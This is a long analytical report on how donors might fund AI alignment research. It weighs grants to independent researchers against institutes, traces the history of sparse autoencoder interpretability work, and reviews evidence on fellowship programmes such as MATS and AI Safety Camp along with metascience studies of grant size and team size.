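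| Outcome | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |
| **All** | **23** | **$803,650** | **$34,941** |

The first two classes hold 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. Sempere put the success rate a little lower, at 30 to 40%, and found it disappointing at first, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. The table can't show whether it was, because hits-based giving works if the successes are very large, and the classes don't record their size.

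The last class is the biggest problem, because it holds 36% of the money. The success rate is 48% of grants if all six of those projects failed and 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere first took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but follow-up on some of the grants found work that brief searches miss because it was unpublished or hard to find. Still, research that a determined searcher can't find has probably not helped many other researchers.

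The classes also depend on what Sempere expected. Someone who received $10,000 to work through textbooks could do as well as expected without discovering anything, and many of the grants were not for research. Sempere published only two of the individual assessments, and neither concerns a researcher. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about alignment. Average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its real value depends on whether viewers become researchers or donors. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000, which kept it open until it could support itself. Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected.

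Sempere kept the other assessments private, mainly to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks and failed. As a result, nobody else can work out a success rate for the researchers alone.

Sempere also did not compare the grants with money given to institutes. Applying the same method to institutes would probably make them look better than they are. An institute has a website and staff whose job includes telling donors what it has done, so fewer of its projects would end up in the class with very little information.

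In the review, recipients who had already done the kind of work they proposed seem to have done significantly better, which can help a donor choose. Wentworth and Byrnes fit this pattern, since both worked unpaid before anyone funded them. The pattern counts against funding complete newcomers, but a donor who funds only people with a track record will miss those who can't afford to work unpaid first. Commenters also told Sempere that the LTFF changed a great deal after 2019, so the success rate may not apply even to its own later grants.

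### Two papers on the same method

In autumn 2023, a team at Anthropic and a small group that included LTFF-funded independent researchers published similar research on sparse autoencoders within weeks of each other. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. If the method works, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal terms or apostrophes.

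The independents' paper had five authors, and their support came from several places:

| Author | Support |
|---|---|
| Logan Smith, who publishes as Logan Riggs | LTFF stipend of $40,000 every six months for two years |
| Hoagy Cunningham | MATS, and $35,923 from the LTFF |
| Aidan Ewart | $7,929 from the LTFF for six months of part-time research |
| Robert Huben | Open Philanthropy grant |
| Lee Sharkey | Post at Apollo Research |

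The LTFF's grants to Cunningham and Ewart are dated October 2023, a month after the paper appeared. Cunningham's was partly for drafting a paper on the project, so it may have covered some of the earlier work. CoreWeave, a cloud company, provided computing power through the research group EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave credits for its models. Calling this an LTFF project, or even a project by independents, is therefore a simplification, since one author worked at an institute and another came through a fellowship programme.

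In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the method to two small public models. To test whether the features were meaningful, they had GPT-4 describe each one from examples of text that activated it. A second model then used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other text, and more accurate predictions gave the feature a higher score. The features scored higher on average than single neurons, random directions and directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in the early layers but almost disappeared in the last one.

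They also tested whether the features affected what the model did. In sentences where the model had to work out who received something, they could change its answer by editing fewer features than one of the standard methods required. The main weakness was that the autoencoder lost information. When they replaced one layer's activity with the autoencoder's version, the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose from 25 to 40. Still, the work was cheap, with one training run taking less than an hour on a single chip.

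*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had 24 authors, all at Anthropic. They studied a simpler model, with only one layer, but in far more depth. They trained their autoencoders on 8 billion data points, at least 160 times as many as the independents used, and found that more data made the features sharper. They examined one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail, argued that the typical feature was interpretable, and released visualisations of 90 dictionaries so that others could check. They also advised readers on training their own autoencoders.

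Linchuan Zhang thought the two projects together were among the most meaningful advances in AI safety that year. When a draft of the LTFF's report circulated, a senior figure in technical AI safety objected strongly. According to Zhang and colleagues, this person thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable because only Anthropic had produced enough evidence to make the method worth extending. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelming, and admitted to lacking the technical knowledge to judge it.

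The objection is right that Anthropic's paper offered deeper evidence. A researcher deciding whether to spend a year on sparse autoencoders would have learned more from it. But a later survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), cites both papers as the work that established the approach in modern language models. The independents had also shown that the approach worked on models with several layers, which Anthropic's paper had not.

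The LTFF grants in the table total about $204,000, including two full years for Smith, who probably spent some of that time on other things. The total leaves out computing, MATS and the two authors whom others paid. Anthropic hasn't published what its paper cost. If its five core contributors each spent six months on it, at MIRI's average of $232,000 a year, it cost about $580,000, and Anthropic almost certainly pays more than MIRI. On these rough guesses, Anthropic's paper had to be nearly three times as valuable to be as good a use of money, and the senior figure would presumably say it was.

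However, the donor could not have funded Anthropic's paper, because Anthropic is a company that pays its own safety team. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether the donor should have supported an institute instead. It is more useful as evidence that a paper on sparse autoencoders would still have come out in October 2023 if the LTFF had paid nobody.

One of the independents wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both teams had followed an earlier report by Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, but wasn't sure how directly it had influenced Anthropic. A reader commented that when many teams race for the same easy discoveries, no single team is critical. If that was true here, the independents' grants bought a discovery a few weeks early, plus a replication on a different part of a different model. The replication was worth something, because neither team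 could be sure that its result wasn't a quirk of its own setup, but it was worth much less than being the only team to find the method.

The grants also helped train people whom Anthropic later hired. By January 2025, Cunningham was writing with Anthropic's interpretability team (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, *Circuits Updates*, 2025). That is a success for a donor who wants more alignment research anywhere, but not for one who wants researchers outside the companies.

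### How sparse autoencoders have fared

Researchers quickly scaled up the method. In 2024 Anthropic used it to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and other companies built large dictionaries of features of their own. Researchers could identify features for famous places, sarcasm and errors in code, and change a model's behaviour by turning some of them up or down.

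Later results were less encouraging. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help with a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples. The probes were nearly perfect, even when users disguised their requests in ways that hadn't appeared in training. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probes on the new disguises. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only half of the gap.

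The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and guessed that the field had put too much into the method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also matched some of the method's apparent successes with simpler tools.

A more basic doubt concerns the tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features and checked how many an autoencoder could find. In the more realistic of their two setups, three of the four designs reproduced the data well but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

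They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted versions did about as well as normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing model behavior. Cunningham and colleagues had shown in 2023 that autoencoders outperform random directions, but the restricted versions are a harder baseline to beat because the rest of the autoencoder can still learn. A high score on the usual tests is therefore weak evidence that the method has found the model's real concepts.

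Sparse autoencoders still have uses. The DeepMind team found them helpful for spotting flaws in its data. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, call them a valuable tool for studying behaviour that matters for safety, such as a model's awareness that someone is testing it. But even a short transcript can activate thousands of features, many of them about grammar. The Anthropic researchers' version averages the model's activity over a whole turn of conversation, which leaves far fewer features to read.

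Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a feature can help control a model even when researchers misunderstand how the model uses it. They also warn against reading too much into single comparisons. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a simpler method scored 84.5 and sparse autoencoders scored 42.3, but the two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoders may not account for the whole gap.

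The companies that invested most in breaking a model down into all its concepts have become less hopeful about that original goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was turning to more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from fully decomposing models and towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months.

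How successful the 2023 grants look therefore depends a great deal on when someone judges them. A reviewer in mid-2024 would probably have rated them far more successful than expected. A reviewer in mid-2025 might have said that they helped start a fashion that absorbed hundreds of researchers and disappointed them. By late 2026 the method looks like a useful tool with well-understood faults. Sempere waited two years before judging the LTFF's early grants, which would have been too soon for the 2023 grants.

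### Rating organisations

Donors who want to compare institutes have even less to go on. In a week-long trial for Manifund, an evaluator spent about 20 hours trying to estimate how much good an extra donation would do at different AI safety nonprofits. There were more than 50, too many to assess, so the evaluator narrowed the list to 13 whose work might help make superintelligent AI safe. Only six were publicly asking for donations, and five of those had fewer than ten full-time staff. The evaluator was still unsure how to rank the six.

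Much of the difficulty was a lack of information. Often a donor can see only an organisation's own appeal and that larger funders haven't funded it, which might mean that they turned it down or that it never asked. The evaluator noticed that Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus, a small research group, several months after Manifund gave it a start-up grant, but could not tell why Open Philanthropy had chosen Timaeus over similar groups. Donors to new organisations hope that a large funder will follow them, as apparently happened here.

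The pseudonymous donor Larks and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz have both reviewed organisations one by one. Their reviews help a donor who shares the reviewer's views about which research matters. Open Philanthropy and Longview published the criteria they use, but a donor can't tell from the criteria how any particular institute did on them.

There seems to be no published count of papers or citations per dollar across alignment institutes. Someone could make one from tax filings and publication lists, but it would be a poor guide. A count of alignment papers would miss most of what MIRI, METR and Apollo do. The two sparse autoencoder papers would do very well on citations per dollar, even though some of those citations come from critics of the method, including Korznikov and colleagues.

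A better measure might be whether anyone uses the work. A donor could ask each institute to name its three most useful results from two years ago and say who has built on them or changed a decision because of them. The institute will choose flattering examples, but the donor can contact the people it names. A donor could ask independent researchers the same question. Wentworth has already said that close to nobody has usefully built on his technical results.

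### Grant size in Canadian science

Researchers who study science itself have much larger samples than anyone in alignment, but most of the scientists they studied had university posts, which changes what a grant pays for.

In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Fortin and Currie asked whether a funder gets more from a few large grants or many small ones. They compared the size of each researcher's funding with their results over four years, using university researchers in three disciplines funded by Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. They measured results by the number of papers, the citations to those papers, the citations to the most cited one, and the number of highly cited papers.

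Researchers with more money did better, but only slightly, and each extra dollar generally added less than the one before. Those who also had money from the country's health research council were no more productive than those who didn't. When a researcher's funding went up, their results did not reliably improve.

As a hypothetical example of diminishing returns, suppose a researcher's output grows with the square root of their funding. One person with the donor's $500,000 would then produce about 3.2 times as much as someone with $50,000, but ten people with $50,000 each would together produce ten times as much. Fortin and Currie similarly recommended that funders aim for diversity instead of concentrating money on the researchers they think are best.

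The Canadian study is a weaker argument for independent researchers than it looks, because it is about money per researcher. It counts against giving one person much more than they need, whoever employs them. If an institute spends $500,000 on ten people, each of them has $50,000, so the study doesn't count against funding the institute.

The Canadian researchers also already had salaries. Their grants paid for students, equipment and materials, and a researcher with half the grant could still run a smaller laboratory. An independent researcher with half a stipend may have to take another job, so the first $50,000 can matter far more in alignment than it did in the study. The study's result applies best to a professor with a salary, or to an institute asking for money it could manage without.

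The study compares researchers who weren't chosen at random, which is a common weakness. Funders tend to give larger grants to researchers who already publish more, which should make large grants look better than they are, so the weak result is more striking. But some kinds of research need expensive equipment to produce any papers, and counting papers per dollar will make that research look inefficient even when it is important. The same is true of alignment experiments that require a lot of computing.

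### Funding people or projects

Supporters of funding individuals often rely on *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compares two ways of funding biology in the United States. The National Institutes of Health usually funds a specified project for three to five years, and reviewers want early results before renewing it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds a scientist for five years and encourages them to change direction if they want to. Its first review is fairly lenient, and scientists who fail a review get a further period of reduced support.

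The economists compared 73 scientists whom Howard Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and had mostly relied on National Institutes of Health funding. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers were most like those of the Howard Hughes scientists. After their appointments, the Howard Hughes scientists published about 39% more papers than the comparison group and about 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations.

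They also published about 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. A funder practising hits-based giving should be happy with both results.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freedom, because Howard Hughes also gave its scientists more money. Its selectors may have spotted promise that doesn't show in a publication record, and weighting scientists by their earlier careers can't correct for that. Some of the gain may also come from prestige, if a Howard Hughes appointment helps a laboratory attract better students.

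Even if the whole effect came from the way Howard Hughes funds people, a typical alignment stipend offers only part of what Howard Hughes provides. LTFF grantees often had the freedom to change direction. One of Logan Smith's grants was officially for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers, yet the best-known work from that period was on sparse autoencoders. But Smith was funded for six months at a time, while a Howard Hughes scientist was funded for five years. Someone who has to apply for renewal after four or five months can't easily spend a year on an idea that may fail.

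In this respect a job at an institute with good reserves may be closer to the Howard Hughes model than a stipend is, because the employee can survive a bad year, although a manager may choose the topic. Hubinger's idea of giving proven researchers "a sort of tenure" would provide both freedom and time. With $500,000, the donor could pay one independent researcher about $100,000 a year for five years, but would be risking all of it on one person. The biologists in the study had also already proved themselves in their own laboratories, so their results are almost no evidence of whether a newcomer would use five years of freedom well.

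### Small and large teams

The case for small groups often rests on Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They studied more than 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software from 1954 to 2014, and wanted to know whether each one replaced earlier work or built on it. Their measure looks at what later papers cite:

*D* = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*)

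Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite its references but not the paper. A score near 1 means people stopped citing the older work once the new paper appeared, while a score near −1 means they kept citing the two together. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the older work, *D* is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4.

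As teams grew from one person to 50, the typical paper fell by about 70 percentiles in disruption, software by about 50 and patents by about 30. Large teams' papers still attracted more citations on average. Wu and colleagues concluded that small teams tend to open up new directions and large ones to develop existing ideas, so a healthy field needs both.

*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) describes a serious problem with the measure. Reference lists have grown longer, and the more works a paper cites, the more later papers will happen to cite one of them too. Suppose the paper in the example had also cited some popular works, and ten more later papers cited only those. *D* would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, although the paper was no less original.

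When Petersen and colleagues allowed for this, the link between team size and disruption became very small, and among teams of eight or more it reversed, with larger teams slightly more disruptive. The original finding may therefore be due in large part to how authors cite. It was also only a correlation. People may form large teams because a problem is already well defined, in which case splitting the team up would not make its work more original.

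The history of sparse autoencoders fits the original finding. Three people wrote the early report that both teams followed, five wrote the independents' paper, and 24 produced the most thorough demonstration. But one case isn't enough to confirm a disputed statistic. It also doesn't favour stipends over institutes, because small teams can work inside larger organisations too.

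## Whether early grants launch research careers

A grant can start a research career as well as fund research. If a donor pays a newcomer $40,000 for six months and the newcomer then works on alignment for twenty years, most of the benefit comes after the grant ends, when somebody else is paying. The cost comparison between stipends and institutes left this benefit out. It could justify a grant that produced no useful research during those six months, as long as the newcomer would not have had the same career anyway.

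### What a first grant provides

The simplest benefit of a grant is time. An engineer who studies alignment for five hours a week after work needs four years to put in the hours that a six-month stipend allows, and few people keep that up.

A grant can also leave someone with work to show employers. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small project teams with a research mentor. When the consultancy Arb Research surveyed former participants, 14 of 20 had listed their camp project on later applications, and two of those 14 thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a safety job.

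Winning a competitive grant is also a signal to employers. Those who can't judge a newcomer's research may trust a fund or programme that has turned down most of its applicants. This helps the grantee and saves the employer some time on interviews, but the field gains less if the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

Finally, some grants introduce people to colleagues. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through the programme. When asked what had been valuable, 82% said their fellow participants were the best part or a significant part, and 72% said the same of their mentors. Someone who spends an upskilling grant studying at home gets the time and perhaps the signal, but has to find colleagues on their own.

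In a later survey, from 2025, alumni described how MATS had helped them. They mentioned better research or technical skills most often (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter more than skills, which is true only if the last three are added together. If it is right to add them, a good part of a first grant's benefit comes from making a capable person visible to employers.

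### Careers that began with a grant

Hoagy Cunningham went from MATS and an LTFF grant to working with Anthropic's interpretability team. Marius Hobbhahn went from a PhD to MATS and then founded Apollo Research, which he says would not exist without the programme.

A less famous grantee had spent three and a half years as a software engineer, including a year and a half at Amazon, and was halfway through an online machine learning course when the LTFF awarded them an upskilling grant. As they explain in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, they then won a place at MATS to work under the researcher Owain Evans, alongside at least three PhD students from leading universities. The grant had served its purpose, but in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, the same person admits to not getting much done at MATS, partly through their own mistakes. They gave up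 testing models because they couldn't see how it would help, and moved to mechanistic interpretability two weeks before GPT-4's release made testing look much more important.

Donors hear about careers like these because people with something to report are more likely to write. The engineer published the first account partly because at least three people had asked how the grant worked. Someone who studied for six months and then returned to their old job gets no such requests, and programmes don't feature them on their websites.

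*I'm leaving AI alignment* describes an exception. Its author also had a first grant, time to work and a respected backer, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who funded them for nine months in 2019. The LTFF and another fund then turned down the author's applications. The author had been living on $5,000 a month, which also had to cover social insurance and savings for gaps between grants, and knew of no alignment organisation that would hire them remotely. They left the field and took a software job.

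A handful of stories, good or bad, can't show how often the LTFF's money launched a career. It's also hard to tell from them which grant to credit. Cunningham and the engineer each had both LTFF money and a place at MATS, so either funder could count them as a success. Such overlap is common. In a dataset of 647 people who had attended at least one of nine AI safety fellowships, 21.5% had attended more than one, so adding up every programme's successes would count many people twice.

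### Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp

Arb Research's 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp, which the camp's organisers commissioned, is the most open attempt to count the researchers a programme has created. Its two sources, a survey and Arb's own tracking of people's careers, produced quite different results.

Only 24 of the 249 people who had ever taken part in the camp answered the survey. Four of them (17%) thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to fill in its survey, so 17% is probably too high. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate falls to 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

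Arb tracked 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were online and long enough ago for careers to have developed. It found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it. It then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, who might well have published anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

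Arb was 70% confident in its final estimate of 5 to 10%. Sam Holton, who co-wrote the assessment, had expected almost everyone to be on their way into the field already and was surprised to find clear cases of people who weren't. But with only eight people among 101, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Arb also had to guess what each of the eight would have done without the camp, and it acknowledged that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, who may not have needed it.

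To get a cost per new researcher, Arb divided the camp's proposed annual budget, which ranged from $60,000 to $300,000, by the number of researchers it would create from 100 participants. The first four rows below are Arb's own, and the last two apply the 1.6% from the survey:

| Annual budget | Become researchers because of the camp | Cost per new researcher |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 10% | $6,000 |
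| $60,000 | 5% | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | $30,000 |
| $300,000 | 5% | $60,000 |
| $60,000 | 1.6% | $37,500 |
| $300,000 | 1.6% | $187,500 |

Arb's summary gives the cost as roughly $12,000 to $30,000, which leaves out both its best case and its worst. Those two middle figures pair the lower budget with the low success rate and the higher budget with the high one. That would make sense if a bigger budget turned more participants into researchers, but Arb didn't test whether it does. Because the budget and the success rate are both uncertain, $6,000 to $60,000 is a fairer summary. The last row is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that the camp changed the careers of only the four people who said it did.

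Arb compared the camp with the LTFF's upskilling grants, which cost an average of $53,000 for a full year. The camp looked similar in cost or cheaper, even if every grant created a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. But the camp's budget of $60,000 for 100 people was only $600 each, so participants or their employers were covering most of the cost of their time, which a stipend would include. Most upskilling grants last less than a year, and surely not all of them create a researcher. Five months at the LTFF's rate costs about $22,000. If one grantee in four becomes a researcher because of the money, each new researcher costs $88,000.

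The two kinds of support also come at different stages. Someone the camp attracts to alignment may need an upskilling grant or a fellowship before anyone will employ them. The full cost of producing that researcher then includes the camp and any later grant or fellowship. Arb noted that projects raised about $600,000 in outside grants when they continued after the camp.

Whether a new researcher is worth the price depends on who pays for them afterwards. Arb compared spending $80,000 on a year of an existing researcher's time with spending about $40,000 to produce a new researcher. If a university or company then employs the new researcher, the donor gets decades of work for the initial $40,000. If the same donor has to keep paying, the new researcher competes with experienced people for the same money. Arb tentatively preferred producing new researchers, but it counted anyone who later published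 even once as a researcher and did not judge the quality of the research.

### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tried to account for quality. Its unit is the "quality-adjusted research year", which is a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, at the peak of their career, on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to stop people from fooling models with specially designed inputs. A year that is better or worse than this standard counts as more or less than one.

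The Center estimates the total for each participant by adding up the next 60 years of their career:

∫ (labour × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) d*t*

The Center estimates a programme's benefit by comparing the safety-relevant research participants would do with and without it. In its simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work for 58 years, starting two years from now. Without the programme, their research would have no relevance to safety. The programme therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 years of relevant research per student, or 11.6 years in total, which is 58 years per $1 million.

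Applied to real and imagined programmes, the full model gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | Adjusted years added | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
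| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| One talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The last row matches the donor's budget. The Center counts one year of the scientist's work as 84 years because it assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as average and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It then made small deductions for timing and productivity. On these figures, undergraduate stipends are twice as cost-effective as funding the scientist, but the two would be equal if the scientist were twice as able as assumed.

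Other inputs matter even more. The model counts a professor as ten scientists and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. It also discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so work done five years from now counts for only a third as much as work done today. This greatly lowers the scores of programmes whose participants are still at school. Before the adjustments for timing, changing productivity and people leaving AI, the undergraduate stipends scored 18,000 years per $1 million instead of 340. The Center thinks a 30% discount is also plausible, and a donor who expects the next few years to be decisive might choose a higher one.

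The largest disagreement is about which research matters. The Center estimates that switching between two reasonable views on this could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold. Its staff set many of the inputs after only brief thought, and they invited people who disagreed to build their own models.

The method makes people state their assumptions, which is rare in arguments about grants. But it can't show whether early grants launch careers, because a programme's effect on someone's career is one of the numbers the Center put in.

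### What MATS alumni report

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes. In early to mid-2024 it surveyed people from its first four rounds, and 72 replied, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in alignment and 29% were doing independent research, so 78% were in the field. MATS also reports that 68% had published alignment research, most commonly a forum post.

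The 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 (78% of respondents) said they were working on alignment. If none of the nonrespondents were, the true share was 36%. If all of them were, it was 90%. The true share is probably closer to 78% than to either extreme, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it.

The same survey asked alumni whether they would have published their work if they had never joined MATS, and 78% chose "possibly" or "probably" not. Because this figure combines the two answers, it doesn't show how many people were fairly sure. Others thought their work would have appeared anyway, but later. 10% said MATS had brought it forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

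The founders of new organisations gave more definite answers. Hobbhahn was certain about Apollo. The founder of Timaeus thought something like its research agenda would probably have existed without MATS, but MATS had sped it up by more than a year. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought the organisation would probably not have existed in any form without MATS. According to Kidd, 10% of pre-2025 alumni have founded a safety organisation or team. If even a few of those would not otherwise exist, they could account for much of the programme's value, and an average across all alumni would not show this.

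However, 30% of the alumni said in another answer that they would have come unpaid, although participants in summer 2023 received $4,800 a month. People who are that keen and can support themselves for a couple of months are the most likely to have found another way into alignment.

For its following round, in winter 2023–24, MATS asked participants how they might otherwise have spent the winter. They could choose more than one answer:

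| Alternative | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

Up to 37% would have been doing alignment research that winter even without MATS. For them, the program mainly changed the quality of their supervision and who their peers were. For those who would have been at a technology company, it may have changed their career, or only the timing of their move into alignment research.

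The newest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has 123 respondents from across the programme's history. MATS gives no response rate, but the Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Kidd, puts the number of alumni at 446 in January 2026, so the rate was probably around 28% or a little higher. That is well below the 2024 rate.

Its figures on jobs are hard to use. A breakdown by cohort covers 106 of the respondents and adds up to 95% at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so the two categories must overlap a great deal or contain mistakes. The commentary beside the breakdown gives a different share for safety organisations, 50 to 80% or more. The publication figures look more plausible. Between 64% and 100% of respondents from each cohort in rounds four to seven had published since the programme, compared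 with 33 to 40% from round eight, who had had the least time to do so.

In a review of how it selects fellows, MATS (2026) warns against treating the survey as unbiased and recommends using it only as an upper bound. The same advice applies to the earlier survey.

### Would it have happened anyway?

MATS is more open about its results than most talent programmes. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of them, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and the course provider BlueDot Impact. None had published a comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it had counted.

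The auditor argued that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have entered the field anyway and nobody else would have done the job equally well.

Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 fellows get jobs in AI safety, so it can truthfully advertise a placement rate of 80%. If 50 of them would have found such jobs without it, the programme brought in 30 people. If 20 of those 30 were hired ahead of equally good candidates who then gave up on the field, the programme added ten researchers.

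Alumni can guess at the answer to the first question, but they can't answer the second because they don't know who else applied. Employers do know, so the auditor suggested asking hiring managers who else was on the final shortlist and what they would have done if the alumnus hadn't applied. The only organisation the auditor found doing anything similar was 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, which noted that 15 of its placements involved candidates the employer wasn't otherwise considering. The second question matters most when many graduates compete for few posts.

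A stipend for an independent researcher creates a new position, so nobody else loses a job, but the next applicant on the fund's list may miss out on a grant. The relevant comparison is therefore between the person who got the money and the best applicant who didn't.

One of Kidd's replies on behalf of MATS was that the audit was based on a misunderstanding of the program's aim, which is to get strong people into safety work as fast as possible, even if they would have arrived eventually. This is a reasonable goal if the next few years matter most, but saying that MATS speeds up researchers' entry is a smaller claim than saying it creates researchers. If MATS brings a twenty-year career forward by six months, the donor should count six months of extra research, although those months could be especially valuable.

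Kidd also doubted that a published outside assessment is always better than a private one. Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and Kidd suspected that its staff understood AI safety well enough to assess the programme better than an independent evaluator could. Kidd thought AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less need to. Kidd may well be right, but this doesn't help a donor who can't see Coefficient Giving's conclusions.

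One commenter proposed a randomised trial in which MATS would choose by lottery among its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who pick their own fellows and would not accept people they hadn't chosen. Kidd also said that results would take 6 to 18 months, and that a weaker round in the meantime would waste scarce mentors' time. The auditor replied that none of this applied to a study of past applicants, since programmes already had the scores and contact details of everyone they had rejected and could look up what those people were doing now. The auditor added that even the claim about speed could be tested this way, by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first safety job.

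A donor choosing between funding a fellowship and paying a newcomer's stipend also needs a comparison between fellows and grantees. Kidd has argued elsewhere that the alternative to MATS is for a junior researcher to win a grant, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there. Rejected applicants are a broader comparison group, because some will have found a grant and others will have found nothing.

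ML4Good, which runs training camps, published its own impact assessment after seeing the audit. It reported a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and said it would aim to include rejected applicants for its next cohort.

### Near-miss comparisons in science

Comparing all accepted applicants with all rejected ones would make almost any programme look good, because programmes try to accept the best people. A near-miss comparison reduces this problem by looking only at applicants just above and just below the cutoff. Suppose a funder scores 500 applicants and funds the top 100. The applicants ranked 91st to 100th are probably very similar to those ranked 101st to 110th, and a different reviewer might have ranked them differently, so which of these 20 people get funded is close to random.

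The researcher first checks that the two groups were alike before the grants were awarded, for example in age and publications, and then finds out what happened to everyone in both groups some years later. Any sudden jump in outcomes at the cut-off is probably due to the grant. As a further check, there should be no similar jump elsewhere in the ranking, such as between the 80th and 81st applicants, who were both funded.

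*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) applied the method to a Dutch scheme that gives recent PhDs €250,000. Of the applicants who narrowly won, 26% later won the next grant up, compared with 10% of those who narrowly missed. Over eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much money from later grants as the near misses, a difference of about €180,000. Ten to 16 years after the competition, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the near misses.

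Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the near misses applied for the next grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Among those who applied, about 25% of the near misses and 44% of the winners succeeded. If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, which would have closed roughly a third of the gap. Bol and colleagues found that the near misses applied less often because they chose not to compete, not because they had left academia or moved abroad.

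The grant had no measurable effect at the cut-off on winners' publications, citations or h-index (a combined measure of the two). It did lead to more funding and better posts, and in that sense early money launched careers. The first award itself may have impressed later reviewers, or the winners may have had more time to write a good proposal.

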